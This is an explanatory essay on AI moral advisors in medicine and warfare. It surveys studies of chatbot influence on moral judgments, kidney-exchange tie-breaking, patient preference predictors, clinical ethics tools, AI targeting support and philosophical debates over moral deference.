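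The ratings might have shifted even without the chatbot's arguments. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. The neutral acts wouldn't necessarily reveal this drift, because their ratings averaged about 5.4 to begin with, and drift from above and below could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. A repeat study that chose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would be more convincing, particularly as only 26 people contributed to the result about strictness.

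Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. But their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers mostly stayed the same. A chatbot may therefore change how people describe an act without much changing what they would do about it.

### From imagined deaths to real ones

None of these participants made a real life-and-death decision. Most trolley participants spent a few minutes on an invented case, had no stake in the outcome and would never have to defend their answer. The everyday dilemmas are more realistic, but the worst outcome in them is an annoyed relative. The size of the shifts is therefore weak evidence of how many doctors would change a decision about a ventilator, or how many engineers would change a rule about cyclists.

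The effect could be smaller in real decisions. A doctor can examine both patients and has information the chatbot lacks, which gives her grounds to overrule it. She also has training, colleagues and a legal duty to the patients. The engineer has months to test a recommendation and ask others about it.

The effect of machine advice could also be larger in real decisions than in these studies. Difficulty and doubt made people easier to sway in Tamura's study, and choosing between two dying patients involves a lot of both. Landes, Francis and Everett expect that people may be particularly ready to defer in medical dilemmas, where the details are complex and the outcome is uncertain. If people take advice partly to avoid an unpleasant choice, as Krügel and colleagues suspect, they should be more inclined to take it when a real life is at stake. A long conversation may also persuade people more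 than the single paragraph that most participants read.

Distrusting machine advice offers people little protection from its influence. This finding is the most likely to carry over to other settings, since it appeared in several countries, with both hypothetical deaths and everyday choices. If a hospital's doctors say in a survey that they are sceptical of chatbots, the hospital can't conclude that chatbots don't affect them, and it can't rely on the doctors' own accounts of their decisions either.

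Making a chatbot's advice more consistent could increase the harm it does. Krügel and colleagues gave their participants contradictory advice, so its effects partly cancelled out across the group. If doctors all consulted the same consistent chatbot, their judgments would tend to shift in the same direction, and any error in its advice about age or disability would recur in every hospital that used it.

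One easy precaution is for the doctor to write down her own judgment and her reasons before she asks the chatbot. Its advice could still sway her, since about a third of Tamura's participants reversed a judgment they had already given. But she and her colleagues could then see that the advice had changed her mind, and ask whether the chatbot had told her anything new about the two patients.

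## Advice on medical treatment and the use of force

Unlike a driver in a crash, a doctor usually has time to write down her own judgment and to question or reject a machine's advice. How much the advice helps her depends on whether it is relevant to her decision.

### Breaking ties over kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give them one but isn't a suitable match. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors, so that each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. Surgeons have to do all the operations in a swap at once, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own relative or friend had received a kidney. This limits a swap to a few pairs. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too complex to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms.

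In a kidney exchange, several sets of swaps sometimes help the same number of patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, and the standard algorithm's choice depends on details of the software. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the public's moral judgments to break such ties.

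The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four characteristics of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependants. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its total. Unlike the Moral Machine, this stage let people rule characteristics out.

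Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, and whether they had skin cancer in remission. With two values for each characteristic, there were eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Everyone judged every pair, which produced 8,092 choices. The team converted these into scores with a standard statistical model, in which

P(patient X over patient Y) = score of X ÷ (score of X + score of Y)

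| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | In remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | In remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, someone choosing between the top two types would pick the first about 81% of the time. Someone choosing between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, neither with cancer, would pick the younger one about 60% of the time.

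The gap between 1.000 and 0.236 reflects how many people agree that the first patient should come before the second, not how much more the first patient's life is worth. People could all agree on the order while thinking the difference slight. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It never gives up three transplants to help two patients with higher scores.

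In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the new one both found kidneys for about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm gave every type of patient roughly the same chance, but the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. An elderly drinker in one of these pairs can therefore lose much of his chance of a transplant, even though the new rule only breaks ties.

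The results hardly changed when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. A committee setting priorities for an exchange would therefore only have to decide which patient comes first in a tie, not by how much. The engineer whose car passes a cyclist has a harder question, because her answer depends on the exact ratio between two weights.

Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights. The participants may not have been representative, and nobody told them how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. They also had to choose one patient from every pair, though Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many might have preferred to toss a coin. Even so, the method improves on the opaque, ad hoc rules that some committees use to set priorities, because a committee could simulate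 its proposed ranking and see which patients would lose out before adopting it.

### What an unconscious patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who collapses at home. An ambulance crew restarts her heart, but her brain has gone without oxygen for too long. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

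When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors usually ask the family for a substituted judgment, a decision based on what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors ought to follow that decision. A machine could help with the factual question even if nobody agrees on whether life in a vegetative state is worth prolonging, because the answer depends only on the patient's view.

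Families often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and relatives or other surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 19,526 answers. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make predictions more accurate. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

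Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that uses no information about the patient's character or beliefs. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, even though they were relatives who had known the patient for years. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier than average.

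In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) planned a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. It would start with a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions about people's circumstances, values and experience of illness, and about the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The survey would describe each treatment by how burdensome it is, what condition it would leave the patient in, how likely that result is and how long it would last. A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which preferences and use them to predict a particular patient's preferences.

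*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three ways doctors could use a prediction of a patient's preferences. They could discuss it with the family, follow it unless the family objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. In the last case, the predictor would come close to making the decision itself.

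Critics objected that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence. S's doctors could know that most women of her age and background would refuse feeding and still know nothing about her own reasons. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalized predictor, a language model further trained on S's own writing. The training data could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about imagined treatments. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

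### How accurate the predictors are

Researchers have started to test systems that predict patients' treatment preferences. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. Two of the models' developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticized the idea of a personalized predictor.

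The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6% accuracy alone, because accuracy depends partly on how many people give the same answer. If 65% of a population wants resuscitation, for example, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals. The simple rule of 2007 was right 78.5% of the time, but on different questions, so the lower figure here doesn't show that prediction has got worse.

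In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested whether GPT-4 could predict a person's treatment choices from a sample of their other choices. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off, so collecting more than ten answers from each patient may not help much.

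In the most personal of these pilots, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them. The participants, all aged 40 or over, considered whether they would want resuscitation at each of five stages of illness, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, the highest figure among these pilots. But the sample is tiny, and the agent worked from preferences that the participants had just given it, which is much easier than inferring S's wishes from her old emails.

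People's own inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study in which a language model predicted people's attitudes from interviews with about 85% accuracy, close to how reliably the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. They also point out that nobody can check a prediction with the patient it is for. S can't be asked, and if she recovered, her illness might have changed her views. The best available test is to ask healthy people about imagined situations, which is also how researchers measure the accuracy of families' predictions.

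A predictor that is right 70% of the time could still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose that S's husband has a 68% chance of being right, that he and the predictor make their mistakes independently, and that before hearing from either, her doctors think she is equally likely to want feeding or refuse it. The two will agree in about 57% of such cases, and they will be right in about 83% of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 52% of the time. Doctors could therefore be more confident after an agreement, but they would have almost no reason to overrule the husband after a disagreement. The gain would be smaller if he and the predictor tended to make the same mistakes.

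Experienced surrogates seem to want help predicting what a patient would choose. In interviews reported in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 supported using a predictor but thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Some surrogates worried that hospitals might use predictions to refuse expensive care.

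### A prediction is not a choice

Funer and Hempeler object that even a very accurate prediction lacks the authority of a decision. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a patient who writes instructions is not only giving evidence of what she wants but also making a choice, which is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". Similarly, a man is not engaged until he accepts a marriage proposal, even if all his friends have excellent evidence that he will.

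The objection shows that doctors should follow S's written instructions, if she has any, over a prediction. Earp and colleagues accept this. But it doesn't show that her husband's guess should take priority over the predictor's, because his guess isn't her choice either. Families have other claims to be heard, such as their relationship with the patient and having to live with the outcome. Those claims would remain even if the predictor were more accurate.

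Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when an important one is due, and many of them have left no instructions. Funer and Hempeler would rather put effort into software that helps people write instructions while they still can than into a personalized predictor. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also rejects the predictor, in favour of a different AI-based method.

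The two approaches can work together. Earp and colleagues discuss Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that the predictor draft a person's instructions for her to correct and approve in advance. The instructions would then be her choice rather than a prediction, and her corrections would show where the predictor had gone wrong. The draft would also bring back the problem of influence, since people who are unsure what they want may accept whatever it contains. With a blank form, they would at least have to start from their own view.

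### Advice for ethics committees and intensive care

Doctors who can't agree on a case may take it to a clinical ethics committee. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a prototype advisor built for the same kinds of cases. METHAD covers a wider range of dilemmas than MedEthEx, which dealt only with refusals of treatment.

METHAD applies three principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. A doctor, if possible with the patient, enters 20 facts about the case, including how the treatment would affect life expectancy and quality of life, and whether the patient can make her own decisions. The facts feed into a small network with a node for each principle. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and uses an S-shaped curve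 to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the sum for a patient's autonomy gains 0.8 if she can decide for herself and 0.4 if she is an adult. If both are true, the sum is 1.2, which a standard S-shaped curve converts to a node value of 0.77. If she is an adult who can't decide for herself, the sum is 0.4 and the node's value is 0.60. The nodes keep passing their values to one another until the values settle. The result ranges from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

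The software learns its weights by trial and error. It starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose results come closest to the given solutions. It then combines them, makes some random changes and repeats the process. The training material was 69 cases from the medical ethics literature, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

In a commentary on the project, Coin and Dubljević (2022) report that METHAD agreed with ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The gap suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the training cases. Both figures are rough because the dataset was so small.

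An ethicist can inspect METHAD's weights and object to any that look wrong, which she couldn't do with a language model. But Meier and colleagues left out Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, so METHAD can advise on whether a ventilator would be right for one patient but not on which of two patients should have it.

A web-based tool for intensive care bases its guidance on doctors' decisions. Chorus, van den Bogaard and Elbers presented intensive-care specialists at two hospitals with 25 imaginary patients on life support. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. The tool now runs a statistical model of their choices, and it could show a doctor that most of her colleagues would decide differently.

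Knowing what other doctors would choose is useful because practice varies a great deal between European intensive-care units, but those doctors might share a bias. Meier and colleagues note that people who have never had a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. A model of doctors' choices could reproduce this mistake and make it look like professional consensus.

Language models will advise on nearly any case without special training. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 60 short dilemmas, 20 of them from clinical practice, and asked each model three times whether to take a proposed action. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered yes 39 to 44% of the time, compared with 17% for a much smaller Llama model.

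On average, two models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons. This overstates their agreement, because models that mostly answer "no" will often match by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude gave the same answer all three times in every case it answered, while DeepSeek did so in 85% of cases. Gemini typically reported 95% confidence, but in a tenth of cases it changed its answer at least once.

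Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers, so their results show only that advice depends somewhat on which model a doctor asks. The median dilemma was only 18 words long, and a doctor could tell a model far more about a real patient.

Models may also share a bias that comparing them wouldn't reveal. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that they tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient, although GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases and no ethicists answered them for comparison. A doctor who asked three chatbots about an expensive treatment for a rare disease might mistake their agreement for independent support when it came from a shared bias.

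### Copying a trusted medic

After an explosion, a medic may have a minute to decide which of several casualties to treat first. Experienced medics disagree about such decisions, so there are no agreed answers against which to score an algorithm. In the Moment, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA announced in 2022, tries to address this by comparing algorithms with people whom others trust. Researchers identify the attributes that guide human decisions, measure them in a trusted medic, and adjust the algorithm until its choices show the same attributes.

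*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of triage scenarios for testing this kind of matching. The attributes come from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario tests one attribute by offering choices that express a high or low level of it. A scenario for risk aversion, for instance, could offer a treatment that usually works but occasionally kills, and a safer one that does less good. A language model set to avoid risk should pick the safer treatment.

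*ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing models with different settings on these scenarios. The six attributes are following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for a current patient, utilitarianism, and "moral desert", which means favouring people who seem to deserve it.

In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. With no attribute set, the model recommends treating the thief first because of his injuries. With moral desert set high, it recommends treating the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

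The example shows that the method works, but also what is wrong with relying on it. Colleagues may trust a medic for her skill and calm even though she would make a thief wait, and an algorithm that copied her faithfully would make him wait too. The First Geneva Convention already prohibits such rankings by military medics, allowing only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which they treat the wounded of either side. Someone therefore has to decide which of a medic's attributes an algorithm may copy, and colleagues' trust in her is not enough to decide this.

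Matching the advisor to the medic would be more defensible for risk aversion, where no rule gives the answer and reasonable medics differ. A medic could then get quick recommendations close to what she would have decided with more time. But the model would have to give consistent answers, and *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites a test in which language models had poor repeatability even on a structured protocol for disaster triage. And if there are so many casualties that the medic lets the algorithm do the triage, it is no longer an advisor.

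### Recommending targets

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, decide how much force to use and judge the likely harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In general terms, a decision-support system for targeting combines sources such as aerial images, intercepted messages and movement records. It searches them for patterns that resemble known military targets and gives an officer a list of candidates, sometimes ranked. Other software may estimate how many civilians are nearby. The officer then approves or rejects each attack.

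A system that is rarely wrong about any one building can still produce a list of targets that is mostly mistakes. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 buildings in a city have a military use. A system that recognizes 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will list 95 military buildings and 999 civilian ones. More than nine in ten buildings on the list are civilian, but an officer who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily assume that nearly all of them are lawful targets.

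Even when a target is military, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule of proportionality resembles the doctrine of double effect that Foot discussed. Soldiers may never aim at civilians, but the law sometimes lets them cause civilian deaths that they foresee but don't intend.

Suppose an arms depot stands beside a market. An attack at noon would probably kill six civilians, while an attack after midnight would probably kill one and destroy the same weapons. Software that finds the later time is valuable, and people can judge that time to be better without a theory of what a life is worth.

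However, if the enemy will have emptied the depot by evening, the commander has to judge whether destroying it is worth six deaths. The software can estimate the deaths and perhaps the number of weapons, but it can't subtract one from the other because they have no common unit. The law requires a judgment about how many deaths would be excessive, but that judgment is a moral one. A program could apply a fixed limit, such as five deaths for a depot, but a person would have to make the moral judgment that set it.

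The way a program expresses harm can also hide part of the judgment. An attack that is certain to kill two people and one with a 1% chance of killing 200 both have an expected toll of two deaths. A commander might reasonably refuse to risk killing 200, but she can make that choice only if the system shows her the range of outcomes as well as the average.

### Human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates them. The ICRC says that software that supplies information to a weapon doesn't make the weapon autonomous if a human makes the decision. Armed forces already use decision support to plan attacks, choose targets and assess the results, according to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026).

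In a submission to the UN, the ICRC said that the people who plan, approve or carry out an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful, and remain accountable for that judgment. It accepts that well-designed decision support, properly used, may reduce harm to civilians. It is stricter about autonomous weapons, and wants to ban those whose effects their operators can't adequately predict and those that directly target people, but not every kind, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. The ICRC (2026) has asked states for legally binding rules, and warns that using AI in targeting could erode existing legal limits.

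States describe human control in looser terms. A 2023 directive from the US Department of Defense, for example, called for weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It didn't set a single level for all weapons, so very different amounts of supervision could satisfy it.

Some campaigners think it isn't enough for a human to make the final decision. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules to ensure meaningful human judgment and control. They want those rules to prevent AI systems from being the main basis for life-and-death decisions.

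Much of the disagreement with the ICRC depends on how armed forces use the time the software saves. An officer who spends an eight-hour shift on one proposed attack can check the evidence, ask for more and consult a lawyer. If the software proposes 100 attacks and her superiors expect an answer on all of them in the same shift, she has less than five minutes for each. A human approves every attack in both cases, but in the second she can hardly make the judgment the ICRC requires. Limiting the number of recommendations per officer would address this more directly than a general demand for human control.

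### How the uses compare

| Decision | Time for advice | Consent of those affected | What can be checked afterwards | What existing rules settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's priorities | Months | Passengers can agree, pedestrians can't | Crashes and injuries | Some laws forbid ranking people or favouring occupants |
| Ties in a kidney exchange | Months | Patients choose to join | Transplants and survival | Donor and patient must be compatible |
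| Treating an unconscious patient | Minutes to months | The patient can agree in advance | Almost nothing about that patient's wishes | Known wishes come first |
| Sorting casualties | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | Survival | Medical urgency comes first |
| Attacking a target | Minutes to weeks | None | Some damage and deaths, often incompletely | Civilians may not be targets, and harm to them may not be excessive |

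Consent distinguishes these uses more than time does. While she was well, S could have approved a predictor, chosen what it could read and specified which of her old posts it should ignore. Even a wrong prediction would then have been an attempt to follow her wishes. Kidney patients can learn an exchange's priorities before they join, although someone who urgently needs a transplant is hardly free to refuse. People living near an arms depot haven't agreed to anything, and the commander's advisor serves the side attacking them.

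Feedback is good on the factual parts of these decisions and poor on the moral parts. A program that reads scans can learn from later biopsies about tumours that both it and the radiologists missed. METHAD has only the ethicists' verdicts to learn from, so a mistake they all make will be counted as correct. In targeting, the factual feedback can be poor too, because armed forces may not be able to reach a site after an attack, and they can wrongly record a dead civilian as a fighter. If that record goes back into the system as a correct identification, the system will become more likely to classify similar people as fighters.

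Professional rules settle some moral questions in medicine and the use of force. Doctors and officers already know that a competent adult may refuse treatment and that a hospital may not be attacked simply because enemy families use it. Software can still help by checking a plan against such rules, for instance by flagging a clinic on the target list. The rules don't settle which of two patients should get the only ventilator, or whether six deaths from an attack would be excessive. Doctors and commanders most want advice on these questions, but the designers have no agreed standard to build into the machine.

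## Whether to accept a moral judgment on a machine's word

The doctor with one ventilator and two patients thinks the older man should have it because he arrived first. Her advisor recommends the younger woman. She has ten minutes to decide and can't see why the advisor would be right. But suppose she knows that in choices like this, she is right 80% of the time and the advisor is right 95% of the time.

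If her only reason for believing that the woman should have the ventilator is that the advisor recommends it, this is moral deference. Experiments suggest that people often defer to machines in this way, regardless of whether they say they trust them. Philosophers debated whether anyone should defer on moral questions well before chatbots existed.

### The case for deferring

Well-meaning people can still make bad moral judgments. Landes and colleagues point out that we can't process all the information that matters to a moral decision, that biases and gut reactions distort how we use the information we do process, and that we sometimes fail to do what we know is right. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1995 that machines might reason better about morality because they are tireless, impartial and consistent. Language models are less consistent than he hoped, but this example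 assumes that the advisor is better than the doctor.

In 1,000 such choices, the doctor would get 200 wrong by herself and 50 wrong by always following the advisor. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on 770 of the choices and be right on 760 of those. On the 230 where they disagree, the advisor will be right 190 times and the doctor 40 times.

If the right choice is always the patient with the better odds, and the odds are always 70% and 40%, each wrong choice loses 0.3 lives on average. Always following the advisor would then save about 45 more lives than the doctor would save alone.

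The philosopher David Enoch defends deference on similar grounds in *Moral Deference*, published in 2014 as *A defense of moral deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimize our risk of doing wrong, which can make deferring to a moral expert admirable and even obligatory. On this view, a doctor who ignores someone with better moral judgment because she prefers to make up her own mind is taking a risk with someone else's life.

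She may still have grounds to overrule the advisor in a particular case, for instance if she notices that someone entered a patient's age incorrectly. But when the two disagree, the odds are 190 to 40 in the advisor's favour. To prefer her own view, she needs evidence that is nearly five times as likely to turn up when the advisor is wrong as when it is right. Feeling confident is rarely evidence that strong, since she probably felt confident in many of the 200 cases she got wrong.

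The case for deferring depends on three claims, all of which critics have challenged: the choice has an answer that the doctor can get wrong, she has good reason to think the advisor gets it right more often than she does, and she loses nothing of similar importance by taking its word.

### Seeing why an act is right

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions. He happily relies on Google Maps to find a restaurant, but thinks there would be something wrong with asking Google Morals whether it is wrong to cause animals pain and simply believing the answer. Paulina Sliwa, who defends relying on moral testimony, discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat. Eleanor realizes that eating it raises moral issues, but takes someone else's word on them instead of thinking further.

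The philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011) that this unease is hard to explain if moral facts exist. Some people would presumably be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, she did not think the puzzle arises for people who deny that moral facts exist.

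Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) explains the unease by distinguishing knowing that an act is right from understanding why. On her account, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. That person can also work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, in this case and in similar ones. Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*) and doesn't merely have access to one.

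A doctor who defers to the advisor has only its verdict to guide her. If two patients with equal odds arrive next week, and one has waited six hours longer, she won't know whether this week's verdict is relevant to them. She also can't explain her choice to the older man's family.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that deferring to others' moral judgments is incompatible with morally worthy action, because a good act deserves full credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Howell thinks this conclusion is hasty. Two people can learn from a priest that lying is wrong, and one may then tell the truth because lying is wrong, while the other does so because the priest said so. Similarly, a doctor could learn from a moral advisor system what is right and then do it because it is right.

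Howell also doubts that a lack of understanding is the whole problem. In one of his examples, Sam has written an excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He must decide whether to cut up a healthy man for organs that would save five others, so he asks Google Morals which theory is true. When it answers "utilitarianism", he concludes that he should take the organs. If that answer is correct, Sam understands his verdict as well as anyone could, but something still seems wrong with him. Howell argues that a belief formed this way is cut off from the person's character. It doesn't come from their feelings, intuitions and motives, and it may not change them.

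However, Howell thinks the fault lies in the person who needs to defer, not in deferring. He says that normal people should certainly defer in extreme cases, when time is short and doing nothing would have dire consequences. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, makes a similar reply to Hills. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but it doesn't follow that it is bad, or that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. If the doctor ignores the advisor, she still won't understand the case, and she is more likely to get it wrong.

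Rodríguez-López and Rueda add that someone who cares only about improving her moral understanding is as much at fault as someone who doesn't care about it at all. The claim of the patient who should have the ventilator far outweighs the doctor's wish to develop as a moral agent. The patient could reasonably object to dying for the sake of the doctor's education.

The doctor can also defer on only part of the question. Howell sees little wrong with deferring about facts, such as each patient's chance of survival. He is more troubled by people who defer about how their own values apply to a case, and most troubled by those who defer about which values to hold. If the doctor already believes that the better odds should decide, she needs the advisor only for the odds, and she can explain her choice to both families. If she thinks order of arrival should decide, better survival estimates won't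 settle her disagreement with the advisor, and she would have to defer to it about what matters in order to accept its judgment.

The objection from understanding is therefore weak in the ten minutes before the decision, but stronger in the months before. A committee writing a hospital's ventilator policy has time to understand the reasons for the policy, and will need them when a case comes up that it doesn't cover.

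### Recognizing a moral expert

This helps the doctor only if she has good reason to believe the 95% figure. We normally judge experts by their record, but to check a record of moral judgments we need to know which ones were correct. Howell points out that either we can't tell whether the expert is reliable, or we can already answer the questions ourselves and don't need the expert.

He thinks we can escape it. Someone who judges well about one range of cases can test an expert on those, then rely on her about others. We can also accept other people's word that an expert is reliable, as we do with scientists whose work we can't check. Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe a man who tends to react impulsively and regret it. If his friend's reactions are usually the ones he endorses two days later, he has good evidence that his friend judges better than he does. They also suggest looking at how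 people who followed an expert's advice are doing, and consulting more than one expert when experts disagree.

For the ventilator, these methods measure different things:

| What "right" could mean | How to measure it | What a score of 95% would show |
|---|---|---|
| The patient with the better odds gets the ventilator | Compare survival estimates with later records | The estimates are good enough to rank patients |
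| The choice matches an ethics panel's | Give the panel the same cases | The advisor shares the panel's views |
| The choice is one the doctor would endorse after two days' thought | Ask her again later | The advisor predicts her considered opinion |
| The choice follows hospital policy | Check it against the policy | The advisor applies the policy reliably |
| The choice is morally right | No agreed method | The advisor is a moral expert |

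The first measure is the most objective, but a hospital can't learn how a patient who didn't get the ventilator would have fared on it. It can only check the estimates across many patients. The case for deference needs the last measure, unless an independent argument shows that one of the others amounts to the same thing. The estimate of 45 lives saved also depends on this, because if it is right to treat whoever arrives first, making more of the right choices could lead to more deaths.

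Comparing an advisor and a doctor against a panel's verdicts can make the better judge look worse, because the panel can be mistaken. Suppose the advisor matched the panel in 950 of 1,000 cases and the doctor matched it in 800, but the panel was wrong in 150, perhaps because its members underestimate how good life with a disability can be. If the advisor copied all 150 mistakes and disagreed with the panel only where the panel was right, it was right in only 800 cases. If the doctor's 200 disagreements with the panel included all 150 of its mistakes, she was right in 950. Nothing in the test would reveal that the true scores were the reverse of the measured ones.

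The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on a moral theory. A utilitarian and someone who believes in strict queuing could both examine the advisor's record, agree on what it recommended in every case, and still disagree about whether it is an expert. To resolve that disagreement, they would first have to settle the question that the doctor wanted the advisor to answer.

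Testing an expert on familiar cases, as Howell suggests, also carries a risk, because a good average score can hide weakness on hard cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments of real moral dilemmas with people's. The models matched people where people largely agreed, but failed to capture the range of views where people disagreed. If 900 of 1,000 test cases are easy, an advisor that is right in 891 of those and in 59 of the 100 hard ones scores 95%. A doctor who is right in 80% of each kind scores only 80%, but she is a much better judge of hard cases like the ventilator case.

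Existing tests may not measure the relevant ability, which is applying moral principles to particular cases. *Position* (2026) argues that they instead mostly show what models appear to value.

### An expert with nothing to lose

Some critics doubt that a machine could be a moral expert, however well it scores. Language models produce plausible-sounding text, which some writers call bullshit, meaning that it is produced without regard for the truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, which isn't true of a language model. For example, a doctor who chooses a younger patient over an older man has to face the man's family. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a moral adviser must be able to stand behind their words. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* disputes this argument.

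*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-person experience matters in coming to understand morality. If that is right, a doctor who has watched patients die after weeks on a ventilator may understand something that a model trained on descriptions of such deaths doesn't.

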